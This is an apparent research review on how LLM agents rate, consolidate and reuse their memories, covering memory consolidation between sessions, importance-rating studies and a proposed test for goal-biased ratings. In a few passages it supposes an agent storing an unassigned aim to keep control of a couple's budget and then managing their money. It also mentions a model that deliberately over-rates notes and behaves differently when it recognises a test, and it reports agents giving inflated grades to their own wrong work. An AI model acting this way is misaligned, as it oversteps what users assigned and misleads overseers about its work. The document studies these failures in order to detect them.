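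Anthropic suggests that developers consider deleting files that no one has accessed for a long time. That keeps the directory tidy but is a poor rule for warnings about rare events, such as the note about epoxy, which the kitchen agent might not need for months.

### A separate pass between sessions

Anthropic introduced dreaming for Managed Agents on 6 May 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported. Dreaming moves part of the judgement about what to keep out of the working session. A dream reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated or contradicted entries replaced by the latest value, and new insights added. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* presents dreaming and in-session memory as complementary: each agent saves what it learns during a session, and dreaming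 later refines those notes and combines lessons from several agents.

Anthropic explained the reasoning in its November post on agent memory. Claude writes notes before it knows what comes next, so each note is a kind of prediction, whereas a dream benefits from some hindsight. A dream on Wednesday night can draw on the couple's choice of epoxy resin, but not on what they decide on Thursday.

The post compares this process to human sleep, when the brain replays recent experiences and stores some of them for the long term. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, chemical signals around an event can mark a human memory as important, and the brain then replays it more often. Claude can similarly tag notable events in the session log to make them easier to find later. Such a tag is a provisional importance score. If a dream concentrated on tagged events, what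 Claude found notable while working would still influence what the dream kept.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, lists five jobs for dreaming: correcting notes, linking them into a wiki-like knowledge base, promoting valuable ones, organising them around particular tasks and filling gaps left by earlier sessions. Promotion is the closest to an importance score. The software loads promoted notes into the prompt at the start of a new session, while Claude has to search for the rest. Space for promoted notes is limited because too much preloaded text uses up tokens and makes the model worse at following instructions.

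During a dream, Claude can check its notes against transcripts of what happened. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) describes an example from the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had written down the wrong location for a building near a cave, so it misjudged its own position and kept returning to a route it had already covered. During the next dream, it compared the note with the record of the game and corrected it. It then got through the cave and reached the next city, which a version that kept the faulty notes never did. In this one case, re-rating the note's importance would not have fixed the error, because the note was important but its content was wrong.

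Using a separate run does not make the selection of memories neutral. The newsletter kenhuangus points out that a consolidation system needs a policy for what to keep. Developers can instruct a dream, for example, to focus on coding-style preferences and ignore one-off debugging notes. The dream also works from transcripts that an agent wrote while pursuing its task, and organising notes around a task can let the agent's goals influence the selection again. However, the model sorting the memories no longer has to finish the task at the same time.

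A judgement that a fact is unimportant is easier to reverse here than in the other note-writing design. A dream can pick up a fact that the working agent never wrote down, as long as the transcript is among its inputs. If the dream drops something important, the developer can discard the new store and go back to the original, which Anthropic's software never modifies. Both safeguards depend on what the developer keeps and whether anyone compares the two stores. If the developer deletes Monday's transcript and the old store after a dream has dropped the note about the rash, the agent can't recover that note.

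## How well models judge what will matter later

Researchers can check an importance score by comparing it with the scores people give the same memory, or by finding out whether the memory proves useful. A score can pass either check and fail the other. If a hundred people had read the kitchen agent's notes on Monday, most might have agreed with the agent that a discount expiring on Friday, which it scored 9, mattered more than one owner's rash, which it scored 4. But by Wednesday, when the couple chose epoxy resin, the rash mattered more. Most people would find it odd for a coding agent to give a 9 to the location of a settings file, yet that note might save an hour in the next session.

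It is reasonable to judge a believable character's importance scores by how well they agree with people's judgments. For an agent that does work, it matters more whether the memories it scores highly prove useful later. This takes longer to measure, because someone has to run the later sessions.

### Agreement with people

*Towards the "Digital Me"* (Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that imitates a particular person and draws on that person's memories. It ranks the memories with an equal-weight sum like the one in the simulated town, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rates their importance from 0 to 10. To check these ratings, the researchers had GPT-4o and 73 people rate the same 22 example memories. The people read the same background on the person and tried to put themselves in that person's place. GPT-4o's ratings fell within one standard deviation of the human ones.

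This is a weak test. A standard deviation measures how far ratings spread around their average, so the passing range is widest where people disagree most. If the standard deviation were 2.5 points, the range would cover half of the 0-to-10 scale, and a rater who always answered 5 would pass on any memory with a human average between 2.5 and 7.5. The test also doesn't measure whether a model ranks memories in the right order. If people gave two memories averages of 5 and 7, with the same standard deviation, a model that rated them 7 and 5 would pass on both despite reversing their order.

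If human ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of people fall outside the range on any one memory, so a model that stays inside it on all 22 is closer to the average than a typical person is. But Coll and colleagues report no correlation between the two sets of ratings, and they did not check whether highly rated memories improved later conversations. Nobody in the test had a task to finish, so the test can't show whether an agent's own aims would bias its ratings.

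*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how 13 models rate the importance of information with what they keep when space is short. The researchers prompted each model to summarise documents in 200 words, then in 100, 50, 20 and 10, and treated the information that remained as important to the model. They described the content as questions, such as what the main outcome of a clinical trial was, and measured how much of each answer was still in the summary. They then had the models and 18 experts rate the importance of the same questions from 1 to 5.

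The models' stated importance ratings only loosely matched the importance implied by their summaries. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.56. In one example from astrophysics papers, one model rated a study's limitations 3.6 out of 5, explaining that they were crucial for interpreting the study's reliability, but its summaries implied a rating of 1.1 on the same scale.

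Part of the mismatch comes from noise in the ratings. When the researchers repeated the rating prompt with the questions in a different order, a model's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.45 on average, and at 0.76 for GPT-4o. The measure based on summaries was almost perfectly repeatable, at 0.98. This noise would limit the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and its summaries to about 0.86, but it was actually 0.50, so most of the gap has some other cause.

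The software in the simulated town requests one rating per memory and keeps it permanently, so some of the differences between ratings may be due to chance. Averaging several ratings would help but would take several times as much computation. The mismatch with the summaries suggests that a model that scores its notes could preserve different things from one that simply chooses what to write down. An auditor who wants to know what a note-writing agent will keep should therefore look at its notes instead of asking it what is important.

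The models' agreement with people looks low at first. Stated ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.32 on average, and the summary-based measure at 0.24. But the experts often disagreed among themselves:

| Type of document | Experts with one another | GPT-4o's ratings with experts | Average model's ratings with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
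| Related-work sections, language research | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Discussion sections, astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

In all four fields, GPT-4o agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another. The samples were small, with three to five experts and 10 to 21 questions per field, but on this evidence a strong 2024 model could already take the place of an additional human rater. Newer models may well do better, because the more capable models in the study gave more consistent ratings that were closer to the experts'. These results don't show that the ratings predict what will matter later. A summariser can see the whole document, whereas an agent has to score a memory without seeing the events that follow.

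### Removing the importance score

One way to measure an importance score's usefulness is an ablation that removes only that score. Neither Park and colleagues' paper nor *Measure Before You Manage* includes one. Yang and colleagues ran a version, but it probably disrupted the rest of SF-AMS.

In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) list importance scoring among the parts of their design that have ablation evidence, but none of the configurations in their main experiment removes only the importance score. The experiment uses LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, to compare nine configurations that differ in how they merge, forget, update and search memories.

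The score is also computed by a formula, without a language model. The tested version combines a message's length, its position in the conversation, how unusual it is and how recent it is. To set the weights, the researchers used 483 messages from artificial conversations, each labelled as substance or filler. They calculated how often each signal would rank a random substantive message above a random filler message. Random guessing would score 0.5. Length scored 0.77 and recency 0.51, so the researchers gave length the largest weight and recency almost none.

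That is a sensible way to choose weights, but separating substance from filler is easier than predicting what someone will need. One of the kitchen's owners might mention the rash in six words, and a formula that favours length would rank that message below a long comparison of worktop prices. The same statistic would work for a model's ratings if the labels recorded later use. A developer could pair notes that were needed in a later session with notes that never were, and count how often the needed note was rated higher.

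In the Microsoft results, heavy pruning lowered accuracy. With about 50 chat sessions per question, a system that kept every message and retrieved the ten most similar ones answered 78.4% of the questions correctly. Removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy to 76.8%, a difference small enough to be chance, but shrinking the store to a target of 10,000 tokens lowered it to 57.0%. With 475 sessions, accuracy was 71.2% with everything kept, 70.1% with a 200,000-token store and 38.8% with a 25,000-token store. Kerestecioglu and colleagues did not compare their forgetting rule with random deletion at the same size, so the drops could be due to a poor choice of memories or to a store that was too small.

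Another of their tests measures later use more directly. They processed 120,000 events from the public issue tracker of VSCode, Microsoft's code editor, and checked whether the system kept the events that later activity referred to. Keeping everything gave a precision of 75.4%. The system raised this to 97.2% and shrank the store by 58%. They attribute most of the improvement to removing duplicates, which requires no judgement of importance. Precision also does not account for useful events that a system throws away.

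Other ablations remove whole layers of memory. *RecMem* (2026) describes a system that keeps the raw record of each interaction alongside summaries and extracted facts. On the LoCoMo benchmark, removing the raw record cut the system's score from 81.10 to 51.88, while removing the facts cut it to 70.58 and removing the summaries cut it to 79.94. *HiMem* (2026) similarly reports that the agent's performance fell more without its detailed records of events than without its distilled notes. Neither experiment measures the value of an importance score, but both suggest that keeping a raw record limits the harm from a bad score, because the details that a model judged unimportant remain available.

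### What agents keep when they know what will return

In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) told the agent that its tasks would return, which removed much of the guesswork from note-taking. Their benchmark uses ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out from examples the hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. The agent receives 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, sometimes after a long gap and always with a new grid, so the agent can reuse the rule but not an old answer. Every puzzle has a label that identifies its rule.

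At the start of each session, the instructions explain that puzzles of the same type will return and that the next session will begin without the current conversation. The agent loses one point for each example and each wrong answer, with a limit of eight each, and loses the full 16 if it fails a puzzle. After the agent learns whether its last answer was right, it gets another turn in which it can save notes. It therefore knows the outcome without having to grade its own answer, which models can do incorrectly, and has a clear idea of what will be useful later.

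To separate memory from skill, Lenton and colleagues compare each agent with a copy whose memory they wipe before every puzzle. The share learned is

$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^{*}}$$

where $U$ is the percentage of the points budget that the agent uses, $U_0$ is the percentage that the wiped copy uses, and $U^{*}$ is what the agent would use with perfect memory, paying for each rule once and never again. The bottom of the fraction is the learnable budget, the most that any memory could save. If the wiped copy uses 25% of the budget, perfect memory would use 5% and the agent uses 15%, then the agent has learned half of what it could.

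The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in three agent frameworks (the software that runs the model in a loop and stores its notes), at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They tried three sets of instructions. In the standard set, they didn't tell the agent to save notes. In the second, they sent a message after each puzzle asking it to save anything that might help later. In the third, they told it to write one Python program per rule, check it against the examples, save it, and run it first when the rule returned.

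| Framework | Standard instructions | Asked to save anything useful | Told to keep one program per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime-agent | −1.0, −0.2, −0.3 | 6.3, 7.4, 6.6 | 12.2, 10.2, 10.1 |
| hermes-agent | −3.2, 1.7, −1.7 | −2.7, 8.0, 7.2 | 7.6, 13.3, 10.5 |
| openclaw | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.1, 2.8, 1.2 | 9.3, 7.8, 13.1 |

Each cell gives the savings from memory at low, medium and high effort, in percentage points of the budget. The last column excludes the benefit of writing and checking programs within a single puzzle, because the wiped copy received the same instructions. What the agents chose to keep on their own saved at most 1.7 points. Agents with detailed instructions saved 0.17 to 0.62 of the learnable budget, while those asked only to save useful things ranged from −0.22 to 0.50.

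The stored notes suggest several causes other than poor judgement by the model. In prime-agent, a note disappears at the end of the session unless the agent marks it as global. The instructions explained this, but GPT-6 Luna never marked a note as global in 600 sessions. In hermes-agent, the agent loaded its saved files on nearly every return, but they mostly held general advice about solving puzzles. openclaw promotes a memory only after the agent has searched for it several times, and no memory qualified. When the researchers asked for notes, the agent in openclaw wrote between 47 and 84 per run, many labelled with the right puzzle type, but almost never opened them.

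GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, made better choices. With the standard instructions in prime-agent, it wrote down a rule in words for all 25 puzzle types. But the software showed only six notes at the start of a session, and selected them without information about which puzzle was coming. A puzzle returned 154 times after GLM had saved its rule, and the six notes included that rule 40 times. GLM used 10.6% of the budget on those 40 and 23.7% on the rest, close to the 24.7% that the wiped copy used on returning puzzles. The model had judged correctly what would matter, but most of the benefit was lost because the software usually didn't show it the rule it needed.

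Lenton and colleagues found that a simple rule did better than either model's unaided choices. Their system stores every example the model pays for and shows them again whenever the same puzzle type returns. In a test on new grids after the 200 puzzles, this saved GLM about twice as much as the model's own notes did. It also cut spending by 37% for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model whose own notes had saved nothing measurable. Storing everything was practical because the examples were short and labels made them easy to retrieve, but the kitchen agent has neither advantage.

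Even explicit instructions did not always produce the intended notes. In another experiment, the researchers told GLM to build a library of small, general functions that several programs could share. The library ended up with 75 functions, but only one appeared in more than one program. For 21 of the 25 rules, the supposedly general function was the whole solution to a single puzzle type. The library saved nothing on puzzle types that were new to GLM.

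The benchmark favours programs because every rule has an exact solution that a computer can check, unlike most household affairs. Still, other developers have also moved towards programs. An earlier version of the puzzle-game agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) kept prose memories in the style of the simulated town and compressed 2,416 entries into 106. The newer version stores most of its memory as scripts that it can run. When a script fails, it exposes a mistake that could go unnoticed for many sessions in a prose note.

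### More notes or better notes

Newer models may need less instruction. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on agent memory in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out information it could already see. In another Anthropic experiment, explicit instructions to read notes, test assumptions and save verified findings raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. Stronger models often did better with broad goals than with detailed rules, so Lorica recommends that developers revisit their memory instructions whenever they change models.

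The file counts don't show that better notes caused the better result. A newer model is likely to be better at the task itself, and it might have got just as far with 413 files. Giving the older model the newer one's ten files would help separate the two explanations.

Lenton and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in which GLM worked through the puzzles and wrote notes, and Qwen then tried to use them. When neither model had detailed instructions, Qwen had no measurable savings. When only GLM had the instructions, it wrote a program for every rule, but Qwen still had no measurable savings and opened the right program only seven times in the last 50 puzzles. When both models had the instructions, Qwen opened the right program 30 times in those 50 puzzles, and in the later test on new grids it spent 34% less than its wiped copy. A good note can be useless to a model that doesn't look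 for it, so a memory's usefulness depends partly on which model will read it. Changing the model that runs an agent may therefore also change which of its stored notes are worth keeping.

The researchers then tested GLM's judgement of what to pass on. They showed it every file it had stored and told it to write Qwen a letter with whatever would help most on future puzzles, including unfamiliar ones. GLM could have used up to 131,072 tokens but wrote 1,784. With the letter in its prompt, Qwen saved 25% on the familiar puzzle types, slightly less than it had saved without the letter. When the researchers put all 71 of GLM's files in the prompt, Qwen saved 64%. Those files took up about 89,000 tokens for just 25 puzzle types, so an agent with months of notes would soon have to choose which notes to include.

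## Testing whether a model's current aims raise its ratings

The kitchen agent rated the worktop discount 9 and the owner's rash 4 while it was looking for a cheap worktop. The search may not have caused the difference, because a rater without that aim might have given the same ratings. To find out, a developer has to have the model rate the same notes again with a different aim and everything else unchanged.

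### How an aim can enter a rating

If the scoring prompt describes the agent's role or goals before the request for a rating, that description influences how the model rates the memory. Of the ways an aim can affect a rating, this is the easiest to find and remove, because the developer can read the prompt.

An aim can also reach the model through the working session. When the model doing the task also scores or selects its notes, its prompt contains the user's request, the plan and the record of its work so far. Deleting a sentence that states the goal would change little, because most of the remaining text concerns the same goal. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, warn that a model can infer a user's role from earlier interactions even if nobody states it.

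Training can also give a model lasting preferences, from a harmless liking for tidy prose to a goal of the kind Carlsmith worries about. These preferences would affect a rating even if the prompt contained only the memory, so removing the stated goal from the prompt can't reveal them. A developer would need an outside comparison, such as ratings from people or another company's model, or a record of which notes were needed for later work.

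### What scoring prompts contain

The importance prompt that Park and colleagues published gives the rater only the memory, but their software supplies goals at other points. For example, the prompt that decides whether a character should react to an event begins with a paragraph about the character's overall goals and disposition. In the published design, goals shape what a character does but affect a memory's rating only through the memory's wording. That wording can reveal a lot about a character's goals, as in "Klaus Mueller is writing a research paper."

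The running software may differ from the published prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook that gives students a version of the framework to run, says that "every LLM prompt" includes a description of the character, and that this description includes goals. Taken literally, that would apply to the importance prompt too. The textbook does not go through the prompts one by one, so anyone reusing the code should log the full text the model receives when it rates a memory.

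Other designers add context deliberately. In *Hierarchical Memory Orchestration for Personalized Persistent Agents*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) give the scorer a user profile and ask it to favour records linked to ongoing projects and long-term objectives. *ComPeer* (2024) describes a peer-support chatbot whose model rates the events in its own schedule while playing a role.

| System | What the scorer sees besides the scale and examples | What the prompt favours |
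|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | The memory | Poignancy |
| Chen and Cheng | The utterance and up to three turns on either side | Value for long-term recall |
| Yang and colleagues | One user message and the reply | Stable facts, above all about the user's identity |
| Coll and colleagues | The memory, and the life situation and preferences of the person the chatbot imitates | What would matter to that person |
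| *ComPeer* | The event, and an instruction to play a role | Events that involve the user |
| Liu and colleagues | The record and a profile of the user | The user's traits, constraints and projects |

Context in the prompt can also count against the agent's own affairs. The *ComPeer* prompt instructs the model to score the character's everyday events lower and conversations with the user higher. A designer can use a similar instruction to counteract a preference for the agent's own projects, although it could overcorrect.

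A more lasting problem arises when the context changes and the rating does not. Liu and colleagues update the user's profile continually but rate each record only once, because calling the model again after every change would be too slow. They rely on a second term, the record's similarity to the current profile, to keep the ranking up to date. The part of their formula that combines the two is

$$\alpha I_m + \beta\,\text{Sim}(m, P)$$

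where $I_m$ is the original rating of record $m$, $P$ is the current profile, and both weights are 1 in their experiments. The rating runs from 1 to 10, but cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Suppose the couple finish the kitchen and their profile comes to emphasise health. The note about the discount, with a rating of 9 and a similarity of 0, would have a total of 9. The note about the rash, with a rating of 4 and a perfect similarity of 1, would have a total of 5. If the agent had used both notes equally often and equally recently, the expired discount would stay ahead.

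In this system, the score determines which records are kept in a small cache that the agent checks first. The agent searches the rest only if it judges that the cache doesn't answer the request. On the 500 questions of LongMemEval, Liu and colleagues' agent answered 86.1% correctly with model ratings alone, 86.7% with similarity alone and 86.4% with both. The largest gap is three questions, so these results don't show that ratings the model made while seeing the profile improved the answers.

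### When goal-laden content deserves a high rating

An agent should remember what it needs for the work people have given it. Chen and Cheng point to research showing that people also retain information better when it relates to their goals or to themselves. In *SCM* (2026), a memory design modelled on sleep, closeness to the current goal has the largest weight of four factors:

$$I = 0.30\,\text{novelty} + 0.20\,|\text{emotion}| + 0.35\,\text{goal relevance} + 0.15\,\text{repetition}$$

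Its designers chose the weights through ablations on their own benchmarks, where goal relevance correlated most strongly with accurate recall. This supports giving the goal some weight, although the next session may have a different goal. The formula also lets a developer see how much the goal contributed to a score, which isn't possible when a language model returns only a 9. If a memory's similarity to the goal rises from 0.2 to 0.8, its importance rises by 0.21, and the developer can substitute another goal and recalculate.

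How to interpret high ratings also depends on the wording of the rating question. Mesa-LLM prompts the model to rate how much a memory helps with the task, so a model that rates task notes highly is following instructions. The same pattern would be stronger evidence that current aims raise ratings if the model were prompted to rate what future sessions will need, whatever their topic.

A high rating is a fault if it is higher than the note's later usefulness justifies, or if it favours an aim that nobody assigned.

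A check for usefulness compares notes that received the same rating. Suppose later tasks need 40% of the ordinary notes that the kitchen agent rated 8, but only 20% of the project notes that it rated 8. The agent is then overrating its project notes by the standard it applies to ordinary notes. If later tasks need the same share of both kinds, project notes may have a higher average rating because more of them are useful.

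Counting how often the agent used each note would bias this comparison, because a note with a high rating reaches more prompts and so has more chances to be useful. A fairer method is to decide which notes the agent needed for each later task, including notes it never retrieved. For example, the agent needed the note about the rash for Wednesday's order of epoxy resin, whether or not it saw the note.

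The test must also measure how useful a memory is for the assigned work. Suppose the agent writes "Keep control of the couple's budget after the renovation" and rates it 9, although neither of them asked for this. An agent that goes on to manage their money could use the note often, so counting uses would make the rating look justified.

### What related experiments suggest

A non-exhaustive search found no experiments that changed an agent's goal and measured how it rated the importance of its own memories. Whether agents give inflated ratings to content relevant to their goals is therefore an open question. Several related experiments suggest that they could, and help in designing a test.

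The closest study is Cho and colleagues' work on legal summaries. The study used 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. They prompted OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to summarise each decision from several points of view. For a criminal case, each model wrote as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a defence lawyer and with no role. GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 then checked which of the court's facts each summary included and whether those facts favoured the defence or, in private law, the plaintiff.

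The table gives the percentage of favourable facts included minus the percentage of unfavourable facts included, in percentage points. A positive number means the selection of facts favours the defence or the plaintiff.

| Role given to the summariser | GPT-4o as evaluator | DeepSeek as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| No role, criminal law | 4.7 | 4.8 |
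| Plaintiff's lawyer | 2.2 | −1.9 |
| Respondent's lawyer | 0.6 | −4.4 |
| No role, private law | 3.2 | −4.0 |

Swapping the role moved the balance of facts towards the client in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. These shifts are small compared with the variation between combinations of models, which had standard deviations of 1.3 to 4.7 points for the same roles. The effect on the court's legal reasoning was less consistent. In criminal cases, the swap from prosecutor to defence lawyer moved the balance by almost 7 points, but in private law the two evaluators disagreed about the direction of the shift.

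The summaries with no assigned role were slanted, and in criminal cases they favoured the defence even more than the defence lawyer's summaries did. If a test's only baseline is a prompt without a goal, researchers could therefore mistake the model's default leaning for neutrality. The private-law results are another reason to compare two opposed goals directly. The evaluators disagreed about whether the plaintiff's lawyer had favoured the plaintiff at all, but agreed on which way the summaries shifted when the role was swapped.

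Three annotators with Swiss legal training, who judged summaries of ten cases, noticed a much larger difference. For the criminal cases, they considered every defence summary by o1 favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Emphasis and phrasing may account for much of that gap, since the selection of facts changed so little. The prompts also account for some of it, because they told the defence lawyer to argue for the client and rebut likely objections. The study therefore mixes the effect of having a role with the effect of being told to be partial. A test of importance ratings should state the goal without telling the model to favour it.

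A role can affect a model's output even when the role is irrelevant to the task. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 24 reasoning tasks while assigning it different personas. When asked directly, the model answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical reasoning. Yet it scored 33% lower on average with the persona of a physically disabled person than with that of an able-bodied person. The model is old, and the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. But the mismatch between its answer and its scores is a good reason not to test for bias by asking a model whether its goal influences its ratings.

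Studies of models that grade text provide some evidence about lasting preferences. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), people and a language model scored feedback written by teaching assistants and by the same model. The model gave the teaching assistants' feedback lower scores than the human raters did, and its own feedback higher scores. The difference for its own feedback was especially large on acknowledging what was good in the work and on identifying problems. The model may have favoured a style that it also tends to produce, or the human raters may have disliked that style, so the result doesn't show that the model recognised its own writing.

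If the pattern extends to memories, an agent might rate its own summary of a plan above a correction in the user's words. Quotations from users would then rank lower in retrieval when the store mixes them with the model's conclusions. If the model rewrites every note in its own words, the order would stay the same because all the notes would get the same advantage.

Emotional wording is harder to assess because many designs, including those of Park and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and *SCM*, reward it on purpose. A high rating for an upsetting note may only show that the prompt worked. The exercise in *Agentic Large Language Models* that adds a term for emotional charge makes a useful comparison between two baristas in a simulated café. They have matching personalities and the same moody manager, but only one has a memory that favours bad experiences. The textbook describes the effect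 on behaviour as measurable but gives no figures. The exercise also changes the retrieval formula, so it doesn't show how the model's own ratings respond to emotion. The baristas' experiences also diverge as soon as one of them acts differently, a problem that rating a fixed list of events avoids.

### A test with swapped goals

The test needs two goals that the same agent could plausibly have. For the kitchen agent, one could be to order the cheapest suitable worktop by Friday, and the other to choose materials that won't irritate the owner's skin. The developer writes events that serve the price goal, an equal number that serve the allergy goal, and some that serve neither, such as the tile shop's website being down. The model then rates every event in four conditions:

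- with the price goal in the prompt
- with the allergy goal in the prompt
- with no goal in the prompt
- in a separate call that contains the event but no trace of either task.

In the first three conditions, only the sentence stating the goal should change. The fourth condition matters most for an agent that rates notes in the middle of its work, because the rest of its transcript still reveals the goal after that sentence is removed. To test such an agent, the developer would start it on each of the two tasks, insert the same events at the same points, and request the ratings there. Chen and Cheng's prompt is a good template for the separate call because it contains only the utterance and the neighbouring turns. The developer should either check that those turns don't mention the goal or leave them out.

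The same model should make the separate call, so that any difference in the ratings comes from its input. Comparing the model's ratings with those from a different model, or from people, helps to check for preferences left by its training.

Events in the two groups should be similar in length, emotional strength and grammatical person, as in "I need to confirm the discount by Friday" and "I need to check the resin by Friday". Each event has identical wording under both goals, so these features can't by themselves explain why its rating changes. They can still distort the comparison between goal-laden and neutral notes, and one goal might make the model more sensitive to emotional language than the other does. First-person wording can also be confused with opinion. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system whose prompt requires opinions to begin with phrases such as "I think",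 while a separate prompt generates observations without the agent's profile. If first-person notes get higher ratings in a store like that, the reason may be that they are opinions.

For each goal-laden event $i$, the quantity of interest is the difference between two ratings:

$$d_i = R_i(\text{goal it serves}) - R_i(\text{other goal})$$

If the discount gets a 9 under the price goal and a 6 under the allergy goal, its difference is 3. If the rash gets an 8 under the allergy goal and a 4 under the price goal, its difference is 4. The average difference over all the goal-laden events estimates how much a goal raises the ratings of notes that serve it. The two groups need equal numbers of notes so that a general shift in ratings doesn't change this average. If the price goal made the model rate everything one point higher, the differences would rise by one point for the price notes and fall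 by one point for the allergy notes, leaving the average the same.

### How many events

The number of events depends on the smallest shift worth detecting, $\delta$, and on the standard deviation of the differences, $\sigma$. Suppose the developer wants to detect a shift of half a point, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2. The usual conventions are a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. These correspond to the values 1.960 and 0.842 from the normal distribution:

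$$n = \left(\frac{(1.960 + 0.842)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.802 \times 2}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 126$$

So the test needs about 126 goal-laden events, 63 for each goal, plus the neutral events. A t-test needs about two more goal-laden events because it allows for the standard deviation being an estimate.

Half a point is a plausible increase to look for. In a preliminary check by Cho and colleagues, a model scored summaries for bias from 0 to 10. Summaries written for defence, plaintiff's and respondent's lawyers scored 0.48 to 0.57 points higher than those written for a judge. Those scores measured omissions from summaries, so they are only a rough guide to importance ratings.

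Halving the shift to a quarter of a point quadruples the number of events needed to detect it, to about 503, while a full point needs only 32. A pilot with 20 or 30 events will show whether 2 is a realistic standard deviation.

Rating each event more than once can reduce the number of events needed. If half the variance of the differences came from random variation between calls, averaging three ratings per condition would mean the test needed about 84 events instead of 126. But rating 42 events three times would not replace 126 different events, because repeating a rating doesn't add a new event. Using 126 slight variations on the worktop discount wouldn't work either, because the model would probably treat them all alike. With 126 distinct events, four conditions and three repeats, the test takes 1,512 short calls to the model, plus those for the neutral events.

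### From ratings to retrieval

A shift in ratings matters only if it changes what the agent recalls or when it reflects. To test the effect on recall, a developer can keep the memory store, the access times and a set of later requests the same, and run the retrieval formula once with the ratings from each condition. The developer can then count how many places in the prompt go to notes that serve the goal, and how often a note needed for the request drops out.

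A change in ratings does not always change which memories are retrieved. With min-max scaling, adding a point to every rating leaves the ranking unchanged, although any reflection that starts when the ratings add up to a threshold will start sooner. But a small shift in the ratings of only goal-related notes can change the ranking near the cut-off, as one extra point did when memory A was ranked against memory B.

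Some of the later requests should be unrelated to either goal, because a project note with an inflated rating does the most damage there. The scorer must not see the later requests, a condition that Chen and Cheng set for any test of what to keep. It is also worth following the effect past the first retrieval, because *Memory Contagion* (2026) finds that an evaluator's bias can spread to later episodes through stored experiences, even when consolidation works perfectly.

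### Which results would count as bias

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Notes gain when their goal is in the prompt, and later tasks need them less often than other notes with the same rating | Evidence of excessive goal relevance |
| Notes gain, and later tasks need them as often as other notes with the same rating | The goal affects ratings, but legitimately |
| Ratings change but the retrieved notes stay the same | Bias that this system's weights currently absorb |
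| All notes gain equally, including neutral ones | A change in how the model uses the scale |
| Ratings stay the same in all four conditions but exceed those of other raters, and later usefulness doesn't explain the gap | A possible lasting preference |
| Notes that serve an unassigned aim outrank matched notes that serve the assigned work | Evidence for an unassigned aim, if other raters and later usefulness don't support the ranking |

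The last row needs extra events, such as notes about keeping control of the couple's budget. A goal swap can't settle this case, because editing the prompt can't remove a trained aim. A model that deliberately over-rated such notes might also behave differently if it recognised the test.

A result that isn't statistically significant isn't necessarily evidence against bias. With 126 events and a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.35 points either side of the average. An average shift of 0.1 would give an interval from −0.25 to 0.45, which is good evidence against a shift of half a point or more. An average shift of 0.3 would give an interval from −0.05 to 0.65, which includes both zero and half a point, so the developer would need more events before drawing a conclusion.

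## What happens when a model's own grades are stored and reused

Some agents also store self-grades with their memories. A self-grade is the model's own judgement of whether its work was correct or useful. Suppose the kitchen agent compares three worktop quotes on Monday, overlooks that the cheapest one excludes delivery, and grades its comparison as correct. On Thursday the couple ask it to compare sinks. Monday's comparison is the closest stored match, so the agent follows the same method, leaves out delivery again, and stores a second wrong comparison with a good grade.

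*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern the Echo Gap. The agent gives wrong memories grades that are too high, and it relies most on the ones with the most inflated grades. Self-grades are easier to study than importance scores because researchers can compare them with an answer key.

### How often models accept their own mistakes

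In the first experiment, models answered factual questions and graded their own answers without seeing the answer key. The researchers then used the key to calculate what share of its wrong answers each model had accepted as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% (95% confidence interval 26% to 35%), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 54% (49% to 58%) and the larger GPT-5.4 41% (36% to 47%). The problem therefore occurs in models from more than one company, but these figures can't be used to rank the models because the researchers did not check answers against the key in the same way for every model.

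How many accepted memories are wrong also depends on how hard the questions are. In a store of 300 memories that the researchers used for later tests, the model had graded 144 as correct, but only 15 of those were right. It had therefore accepted at least 45% of its wrong answers. The researchers built this store with Claude Haiku 4.5 too, and they do not explain why the rate is so much higher than 31%.

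### Two ways a wrong grade spreads

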